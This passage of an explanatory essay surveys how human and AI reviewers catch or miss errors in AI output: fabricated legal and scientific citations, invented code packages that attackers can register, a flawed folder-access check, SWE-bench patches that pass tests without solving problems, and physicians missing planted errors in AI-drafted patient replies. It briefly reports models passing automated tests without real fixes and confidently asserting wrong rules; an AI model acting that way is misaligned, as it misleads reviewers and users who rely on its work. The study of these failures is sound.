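Many of the people who file these documents have no lawyer. LawDistrict found that litigants representing themselves accounted for 60% of the US cases. In the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 64% of its entries under self-represented litigants and 18% under lawyers and their firms. The tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI. Some people without a lawyer may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or where to check that a case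 exists.

Lawyers know where to look up a case, but they still account for a sizeable share of the entries. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer, including 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026. The lawyers in *Mata* blamed a research subscription that gave them limited access to federal cases. In *Kaur v. Desso*, which Thomson Reuters describes, the lawyer admitted knowing that AI tools invent citations. He had rushed the filing because his client faced imminent deportation, but the court still fined him $1,000.

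Users may also skip checking an AI tool's output because they trust its brand. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Westlaw is a standard database for looking up cases, so a user could easily assume that its AI tool had already looked them up.

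Invented references are even more likely to go unnoticed where nobody has a reason to challenge them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Journals and the preprint sites that host papers before peer review caught only a fraction of them.

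A separate audit in *The Lancet* covered 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from four large databases, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 closely matched the paper's narrow surgical subject, but peer reviewers could have discovered the fabrication with a few searches.

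In court, lawyers gain from exposing a fake case cited by the other side. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* argues that checking an opponent's citations is a professional obligation as well as good strategy. So courts probably catch a much larger share of invented sources than journals do.

### What the court record leaves out

A case enters the database only after someone spots the error, a judge mentions it in a decision and the decision becomes easy to find. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that errors go uncounted at each of these stages. Most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom appear in the databases that Charlotin and others can search.

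These losses affect all kinds of error, but they probably affect misrepresented cases most. An opponent can prove that a case doesn't exist by reporting a failed search, but proving that a brief misrepresents a real case requires an argument about what the case means, which the other lawyer can dispute. The judge may take the misrepresentation for an aggressive reading, which lawyers produced long before AI, and reject the argument without mentioning AI.

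An invented case is also stronger evidence of AI authorship than a stretched reading of a real one. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes researchers who used Charlotin's cases to calibrate AI detectors because mistakes so bad must have come from AI. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in California. AI-assisted filings therefore seem common, and Charlotin's database covers a small and unusual part of them. But the estimate depends on careful calibration. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, which is also a reason for some caution about Wiki Education's sample.

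According to LawDistrict's figures, the record contains about two fabricated cases for every misrepresented one (53% against 26%). If a fabricated case is more than twice as likely as a misrepresented one to end up in the record, misrepresented cases are more common in the filings. If it is ten times as likely, they outnumber fabricated ones by about five to one. Nobody has measured how much more likely it is, but a factor of two seems modest because fabricated cases are so much easier to prove.

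The large audits of scientific references have the same bias, only stronger. They report only invented sources, because a program can search for 111 million titles but nobody has read 111 million sources to see whether they support the claims attached to them.

Correcting the visible error can make matters worse. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill summarises, someone deleted the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law that had depended on them. The court called this a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false propositions in the brief. After that change, a reader could no longer check the brief easily by searching the opinion for the quoted words.

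Invented cases do damage even when caught. In Bloomberg's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, a New York magistrate judge who had found five of them complains of having to research lawyers' misconduct instead of settling a routine point of procedure. The damage mostly ends there, because a court won't rely on a case it knows is fake. Above the Law, a legal news site, suggests that errors about real cases might be worse because everyone involved could overlook them. This argument about severity is sensible, but it isn't backed by data on how often such errors have changed a ruling.

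### When the tool retrieves real sources

Many newer tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a collection of documents and a language model then writes an answer from the results. The cited sources usually exist because they come from the search. The model can still misread a source or attach it to the wrong sentence, so retrieval should reduce invented sources much more than unsupported citations.

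In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling in 2024. The researchers wrote down their plan in advance, put more than 200 legal questions to each tool and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited did not support it. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that they found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries, depending on the tool, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in another study. Retrieval apparently helped, but the tools still hallucinated, even though some vendors had advertised theirs as free of hallucinations.

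The range combines two kinds of failure, so it is only an upper limit on how often an answer had an unsupported citation. The products have also changed since 2024, but the main lesson for reviewers is still that an answer with a working link to a real case has passed only the easiest check.

A later test by the legal AI company Harvey looked at whole briefs instead of short answers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that another court had set aside, conceded points the client did not need to give up, and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A citation check cannot find a dropped argument. Hicks writes that these errors can look like ordinary legal writing and that the cases cited are real.

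News is a useful comparison because the reviewers knew the material well. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, with serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

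The 31% figure for serious sourcing faults includes missing sources, which a reader notices at once, as well as misleading and incorrect ones, so it isn't a rate of unsupported citations. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, because chatbots use their reporting and compete for their audience. But sourcing was the most common serious fault in these answers, ahead of inaccuracy, and a reader who trusts a familiar broadcaster's name has little reason to follow the link.

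### Whether invented sources are disappearing

Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

The recent counts are probably too low, however. Earlier in the year, Charlotin told Scientific American that decisions had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter, but he now counts more than 400 for each of the first two quarters. The database also grew by 150 entries between Vaquill's count of 2,184 on 12 October and Robert's article. At most 117 of those can be decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older decisions that Charlotin had only just found. If many of them date from the third quarter, its total will keep rising, and the fall from 435 to 376 may turn out smaller.

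Tests of the models themselves give mixed results. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarises a *Nature* report on a more encouraging analysis of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. When researchers repeated prompts that had exposed flaws in older models, the newest models almost never cited academic works that don't exist.

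Both results can be right, because one concerns legal citations and the other academic ones, and the second includes models released up to a year after GPT-5.1. But the academic analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, and new models may do better on prompts that were already well known than on fresh prompts. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, warns that fabricated references in published papers have kept rising, probably because more people use language models, including old ones.

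If invented sources do disappear, unsupported citations will make up more of the remaining errors. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US appeals court that had already noticed this change in February 2026, when it wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of the law. Without invented sources there would be fewer errors in total, but reviewers would lose a useful warning, because a fake case shows that nobody checked the document. A brief full of misrepresented cases looks like careful work if none of the cases are fake.

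### Checking one citation

Suppose a law firm's newsletter in late 2026 claims that a third of the citations that legal AI tools produce are fake, and cites Magesh and colleagues. A reviewer can check the newsletter's reference in three steps.

**Does the source exist?** The reviewer searches for the title and finds the article in volume 22 of the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. This takes about a minute, and software can do it for a whole document at once. The Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers a service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records.

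The reviewer should compare every part of the citation with what the search returns. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of automated checkers, plants errors modelled on real court cases. One type combines the name of one real case with the volume and page of another, so a search for either half succeeds. A failed search doesn't always mean that the source doesn't exist. Blaze News reports that a lawyer for the AI company Anthropic had its chatbot, Claude, write a reference to a real journal article, and Claude gave the article a false title and false authors.

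**Does the source contain the claim?** The reviewer opens the article, searches for "33%" and finds it. Checking a figure or quotation takes a few minutes if the reviewer has access to the text, but many journals and legal databases charge for access. Checking a paraphrased claim takes longer because there is no exact phrase to search for. A page reference helps a lot, and one court quoted in *Who Checks the Citations?* told a lawyer that it would disregard case citations that lacked one.

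An AI tool can also attribute one source's words to another. Above the Law describes a brief that attributed the phrase "make a mockery of the law" to the Supreme Court's *Bostock* decision. The lawyer explained that his AI tool had taken "mockery" from cases that *Bostock* cited, while the court's own word was "absurdity".

**Does the source support the use made of it?** The newsletter fails this check. Magesh and colleagues counted answers to queries, not citations, and the 33% figure was for the worst tool. Their definition of hallucination covered wrong answers and unsupported citations, neither of which is the same as a fake source. They also tested products from 2024. To see this, a reviewer has to read the methods section and understand why each difference matters, which could take an hour and requires some knowledge of the subject.

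In law, the third step also includes finding out whether a later court has overturned the decision. Lawyers do this with a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated each case. Commercial citators require a subscription. A citator does not show whether a case is relevant to the point it is cited for. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass a citator search, and that a reader skimming the case may also miss the error because the case often concerns a related area of law.

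Suppose a brief has 40 citations, and the three steps take 1, 10 and 30 minutes per citation. For the whole brief, the first step takes 40 minutes, the second nearly 7 hours and the third 20 hours. A reviewer with two hours can look up every citation and then search eight of the sources for the claim. That reviewer, however careful, will find practically all of the invented sources but miss most of the unsupported citations.

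Software could handle the lookups and free the 40 minutes for reading. A lawyer will want to start with the few citations on which the argument depends, since an error there does the most harm, but a random sample is better for judging the document as a whole. If 10 of the 40 citations are unsupported, a random sample of eight will include at least one of them about 92% of the time. If only two are unsupported, the chance falls to about 36%. So eight random checks will usually expose a brief whose author never read the sources, but will probably miss the one or two bad citations in a brief whose author read most of them.

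## Software: errors that stop the program and errors that do not

Unlike readers of a legal brief, software reviewers can run what they are reviewing. Running a program exposes some errors immediately, including many that look fine when read. With other errors, the program finishes normally but returns a wrong answer.

### Whether a crash is harmless

Developers who try language models often complain that the models invent functions. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that these inventions matter least of the models' mistakes. Suppose a model writes `sales.average()` for a Python list of sales. The name looks sensible, but Python lists have no such function, so the program stops with an error message that identifies the problem. Like a fake court case, the invented function is a plausible error that takes very little effort to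 expose. The developer can fix it or send the message back to the model. Some coding agents run their own code and correct such errors before anyone sees them.

Willison, who programs in Python and JavaScript, worries more about code that runs but does the wrong thing, like the seven-day average that covered only six days. Code from a model usually has good names, convincing comments and a tidy structure, which can make a reader less careful. He advises programmers to run the code themselves and watch it work, because neither careful reading nor a full set of tests can prove that it does what it should.

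But an invented function does not always cause an immediate failure. Python raises an error for a missing function only when it runs the line that calls it. If that line handles a rare event, such as a lost database connection, the program may run for months before it crashes.

A week after Willison's post, Krycho accepted the distinction in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly* but defended the developers who had lost confidence in the tools. He argues that a tool that gets something as basic as a function's existence wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too. Neither writer offers data on whether code with invented functions also contains more hidden bugs. But even a harmless invented function can be a useful warning, just as a fake case in a brief suggests that nobody checked the other citations. An agent that repairs its own crashes removes this warning but leaves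 any bugs that don't cause one.

### Invented packages

Invented packages are an exception to Willison's rule. A package is a bundle of code that programmers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the download fails and little harm follows. But almost anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and upload malicious code. The next developer who follows the recommendation sees no error, because the package now exists. The malicious code may even run during installation, before a colleague has reviewed anything.

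Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models to measure how often models invent packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. The researchers also reran prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. In 43% of cases, the same invented name came back every time, so an attacker could predict which name to register.

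Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be much lower now, as seems to have happened with invented academic references. The rates also measure opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. Still, one commonly invented name could be enough for an attacker, and once somebody has registered that name, checking that the package exists no longer protects the developer. The developer has to find out who published the package, when, and whether anyone else uses it.

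### What each filter removes

A change to a program usually passes through several filters. First, the compiler or interpreter turns the code into something the computer can execute. Automated tests then run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A colleague reads the change, and finally the program goes into production, where people use it for real work.

| Filter | Errors it removes | Errors it lets through |
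|---|---|---|
| Compiler or interpreter | Broken grammar and, in many languages, missing functions | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Automated tests | Crashes and wrong results on the tested inputs | Wrong results on other inputs, and mistakes in the tests themselves |
| Human reviewer | Errors the reviewer notices or thinks to check, including a misunderstood request | Errors that read as correct, and omissions |
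| Production | Crashes and wrong results that users notice | Wrong results that look reasonable |

Tests cover only the inputs somebody chose, unlike formal proof checking, which can cover every input. The tests may also be wrong. If the same model writes a program and its tests, it can make the same mistake in both, and the tests will pass.

Compiling and testing code before review changes the mix of errors that reviewers see. Suppose a model's code contains 50 errors that would stop the program and 50 that wouldn't. If the compiler and tests remove 48 of the first group and 20 of the second, the reviewer receives 32 errors, of which 30 let the program run. A low detection rate in review may therefore depend more on which errors are left than on how careful the reviewer is.

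### A folder check that reads as correct

Suppose a website lets customers download files, but only from a folder called `/safedir`. A model writes this function to enforce the rule:

```python
def read_file(path):
    path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(path).read()
```

The `abspath` line converts the request to a full path. This defeats a well-known trick of using two dots, which mean "go up one folder", to leave the permitted folder. The next line refuses any path that doesn't start with `/safedir`.

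| Requested path | What the function does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | Allows it | Allow it |
| `/etc/passwd` | Refuses it | Refuse it |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | Refuses it | Refuse it |
| `/safedir_other/salaries.txt` | Allows it | Refuse it |

The function fails on the last path because `startswith` compares characters without checking where a folder name ends. `/safedir_other` is a different folder from `/safedir`, but its path begins with the same eight characters.

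A reviewer is likely to read the check as "the file must be in safedir", which is the intended rule. But the check only tests whether the path starts with the folder's name, so it also accepts files in a neighbouring folder whose longer name begins with the same characters. To find the bug, the reviewer has to imagine a folder that appears nowhere in the code. The careful handling of the two dots makes the reviewer less likely to do this, since it suggests that whoever wrote the function had thought about security.

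The first three paths in the table are the obvious ones to test, and all three pass. Running the function by hand, as Willison advises, doesn't help unless the tester thinks of the neighbouring folder. Nothing crashes in production either. The bug does no harm until somebody creates a folder called `/safedir_backup`, perhaps years later. Customers can then read everything in that folder.

Adding a slash, so that the check looks for `/safedir/`, fixes this bug. But `abspath` does not follow symbolic links, which are shortcuts to other places on the disk. A link inside `/safedir` that points to `/etc` would still let a customer out of the folder, and a reviewer who was pleased to have found the missing slash could easily approve the corrected version. (The example follows one that OpenAI published in its work on contractors who review model-written code.)

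### Reviewing code that nobody had to understand

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026), the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis offers an explanation of why such bugs get through. He points out that a programmer working without AI must understand a system before changing it, because the change will probably fail otherwise. When a model writes the change and the tests pass, that safeguard is gone, because nothing shows whether the person approving the change understands it.

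People also overestimate how well they understand things. Spinellis cites research on the illusion of explanatory depth, which found that students greatly overestimated their ability to explain devices such as a sewing machine or a can opener. A programmer may likewise feel that fluent code makes sense without being able to say what it does in an unusual case. Spinellis expects junior programmers to be at greater risk because they lack the skills they would need to notice what they don't understand.

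He adds that human mistakes often stand out to someone who thinks differently from the author, whereas models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, also leads people to accept wrong suggestions and to overlook what a system left out, such as a missing test.

This essay draws on psychology instead of measurements of code reviewers. Human authors also write bugs that look correct, and reviewers have always had to judge code they didn't write. The difference may be that the author used to understand the code even if the reviewer didn't, while possibly nobody understands code written by AI.

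### Which bugs AI code contains

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews the published research, and a later revision covers 126 studies up to June 2026. Functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, appear in 83% of the studies. Stability bugs, which include poor error handling, slow code and code that is hard to maintain, appear in 59%. Syntax bugs, which break the grammar of the programming language, appear in 48%.

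These percentages are shares of studies, not of bugs, so a study that found one syntax bug and 500 functional ones counts once in each category. The survey therefore shows that more studies report functional bugs than any other kind, but not how common each kind is in the code.

The categories also don't separate bugs that stop a program from bugs that don't. The functional bug category includes both kinds. In one of the survey's examples, GPT-3.5 wrote a function to check whether all the keys in a Python dictionary are in the same case, but the function crashes if a key is a number. In another, OpenAI's Codex wrote a program to count the changes needed to turn a list into an alternating one. The program runs normally but returns the wrong count.

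The research is also weighted towards older models. GPT models appear in 85% of the studies, and fewer than 10% examined Claude. Half of the studies used existing sets of short programming problems, many of which a model could attempt without running its code. Current agents that run their code before handing it over should leave few syntax bugs.

Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers in which most respondents found most kinds of bug in model-written code easy to identify, and syntax bugs were the simplest to fix. They had more trouble diagnosing misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases (unusual inputs like the neighbouring folder). This fits Willison's argument, though respondents could describe only the bugs they had eventually noticed.

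### Patches that pass the tests

An experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows what experienced reviewers object to in code that has passed automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem by writing a patch, a small change to the code, and an automated grader accepts the patch if it passes the tests.

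For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the grader's tests. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR counted that rate as 100% and scaled the models' rates to match. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

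The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer can see such faults by reading. Other patches broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the problem, and the tests had missed these errors. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more patches passed the tests, but maintainers also found more that passed without solving the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

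So expert reviewers catch some functional errors that get past tests. How many they miss is unknown, because nobody established which accepted patches contained bugs. Some rejections also reflect taste or changed standards, as the verdicts on the human patches show. And the models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after hearing the maintainer's objections.

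Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If the grader often rejected good patches, the gap between grader and maintainers would be misleading. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one problem. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of unacceptable patches may have fallen since.

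### When code arrives faster than people can read it

METR paid its maintainers by the hour and gave them a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Reviewers at work have other things to do, and AI has increased the amount of code they receive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging them into the main code.

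The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because it also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical pull request also got bigger, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
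|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. If the percentages and the 3.1-fold growth are measured from the same starting point, then for every 100 pull requests at the beginning, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, of which about 99 had none, so the number of pull requests without human review grew roughly ninefold.

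Two simple measures of quality barely moved, despite the obvious fear that a lot of bad code had entered the product. He et al. describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

The flat revert rate is good evidence that AI did not produce a large number of changes that broke the product, because developers would have had to undo many of them. But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Nobody would revert the folder check, because nobody would know it was wrong. The revert rate is another record of known errors, so it could stay flat while the number of hidden bugs grew.

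Although the rate was steady, the number of reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 2.6 times for bug fixes. The extra fixes could mean that the new code had more bugs or that developers finally had time to fix old ones, and the researchers had no data to tell which. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they could not link a fix to the code it repaired. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain.

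The problem at the company was apparently the volume of code, as the reviewers don't seem to have been less careful with AI code in particular. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Similarly, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers on 300 open-source projects exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI code than about human code.

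Data on how often people review AI code conflict. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

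*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. Among changes that AI agents wrote and public projects merged, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is the usual rate for human code. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the task. The figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether AI code gets more or less independent review than human code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

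### AI reviewers and rules that nobody wrote down

The company that He and colleagues studied made up for much of the missing human review with AI review. Other projects have done the same, but Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. A developer can ignore good advice, so these figures don't measure how often the AI reviewers were right.

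Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested AI reviewers on planted bugs. Each experiment used five short Python functions with one bug apiece, and every model reviewed every function five times. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes at the boundaries of a calculation, such as a page count that is off by one or a leap-year rule that mishandles century years. Claude found all five bugs in every run.

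The second experiment used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude again found three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four of five runs. It never found the last one, a function that estimated interest rates by drawing a straight line between known values instead of using a logarithmic method, as bond traders do. In all five runs, Claude raised a concern about whether the data were in order but declared the calculation correct. A developer reading that review would see a sensible-looking comment and no sign of the real problem.

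The third experiment used five more trade rules and four AI reviewers, including OpenAI's Codex.

| Function with a planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
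| Ship identification numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel function swapped the required reserves, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. The error seems natural because a bigger aircraft might be expected to need a larger reserve. Claude stated in every run that the swapped values were the official rule. A second AI reviewer would have helped if it had been Gemini, but no combination of the four AI reviewers would have caught the medical bug.

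Small clues in the code made bugs much easier to find. In a first version of the second experiment, the comments stated the correct rule, and Zietsman removed them because the reviewer could compare the code with the comments. Amazon Q found the gas bug in all five runs when the code contained an unused line that hinted at it, but in only two after he deleted that line. This suggests that writing the rule down where the reviewer can see it is an easy remedy. Zietsman recommends going further and turning such rules into tests. His own tests caught every bug, but he wrote them knowing where the bugs were.

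Each experiment used five functions, too few for the percentages to show how often AI reviewers miss bugs in ordinary work. Zietsman also did not test human reviewers, and a programmer who had never worked in aviation would presumably approve the fuel function too. A model and a general programmer may miss the same bugs because neither knows the field, in which case having both review the code adds little protection.

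### Students repairing planted bugs

Planted bugs may also be easier to deal with than those models produce themselves. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a task in words, and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the code. If the code was correct, the system asked the model to insert a realistic bug and showed the student the broken version. If the code was already wrong, the student saw it unchanged.

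When students responded to the first faulty answer by editing the code themselves, they repaired 92% of the planted bugs before asking the model again, but only 63% of the natural ones. The typical repair changed 4 characters for a planted bug and 24 for a natural one. A planted bug might be a counter that went up by two instead of one in an otherwise correct program.

Natural bugs often came from the student's request. In one case, a student asked the model to reverse part of a list when the task was to sort it. The model did so, and the resulting program could not be fixed with a small edit. Pădurean and colleagues caution that comparing natural and planted bugs doesn't isolate the effect of planting, because the system planted bugs only after the student had obtained a correct solution.

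The 92% is also not a detection rate for code review, because the students had to find and repair bugs they knew were there. The course had warned them that the model would make mistakes, and failing tests showed them when the code was wrong, often with an example of an input that broke it. A reviewer looking at the folder check has no failing test and must first suspect that something is wrong.

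## Physicians checking AI-drafted messages and notes

A physician reviewing an AI-drafted message gets no automatic signal of a mistake, such as a failing test. The evidence may be in the patient's own message, in current medical guidance or only in the physician's memory of a visit. In one experiment, physicians missed about two thirds of the planted errors. An older study of dictated notes had more encouraging results, with physicians removing a larger share of the important errors than of the trivial ones.

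### Four planted errors in replies to patients

Many clinics let patients write to their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal, and some use AI to draft the replies. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* on how well physicians correct such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area took part. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them.

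Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes these errors. The last column of the table is based on general medical knowledge, not ratings from the experiment.

| Error in the draft | What exposes it | Harm if nobody catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a medication's name | Reading the name closely | None, or confusion with another drug |
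| Outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice | Knowing or looking up the current advice | A late or missed dose |
| Failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Recognising the signs in the patient's message | A delay that could be fatal |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis mistaken for a stomach bug | Recognising the signs in the message | A delay that could be fatal |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill a child who doesn't get insulin quickly. The draft offered general advice about stomach viruses. Such a reply is dangerous because of what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.

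Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address each error adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates. For the ketoacidosis case the number was 15, since only five physicians flagged it. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each left at least one in a message they sent.

These figures also show that physicians can edit a draft without correcting its error. At least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine of them left the draft unchanged, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that tracked only how often its doctors edited drafts would count these physicians as careful reviewers.

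The physicians caught each error, whether trivial or serious, at about the same low rate, between 25% and 35%. Review therefore removed between 25% and 35% of the total harm, whatever severity one assigns to a missed blood clot or a misspelled drug.

Most of the physicians were satisfied with the drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

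### What a simulation with 20 physicians can show

With so few physicians, the detection rates are imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the share of similar physicians who would miss it could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The small differences in detection rates among the four errors could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also had no obvious error, such as a tenfold overdose, though the typo may have come close, depending on how odd the name looked. It is therefore hard to know whether the physicians were skimming everything or reading properly and missing only what seemed plausible. Every message came with a draft, so the experiment can't show how many physicians would have missed the child's ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

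Physicians might catch more or fewer errors in practice than in the study. A family doctor may know the child and can telephone the parents, and a real patient gives the doctor more reason to be careful. But four faulty drafts in 18 is a high rate, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. The researchers suspected that a run of good drafts had made the physicians less vigilant.

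In practice, clinicians also leave most drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system had drafted replies to every message, including the many that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found low use in real-world pilots, and clinicians nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it. The share of drafts sent unedited in the simulation may therefore be unusually high. But low use protects patients only if clinicians tend to discard the drafts that contain errors, and they may discard drafts because they prefer to write their own replies.

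A larger study suggests that real drafts have omissions similar to the planted ones. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations involving 10,105 patients, which found that AI replies were often too long and did not ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, and the AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. The physician caught the omission by thinking about the problem independently. A reviewer who only checked the dietary advice could have found it reasonable and sent the draft.

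### Mistakes in AI-written visit notes

AI scribes are programs that record a conversation between a physician and a patient and draft the note for the medical record. Because the physician reviewing the note was at the visit, they have an advantage over most reviewers of AI output and over other clinicians who later rely on the note.

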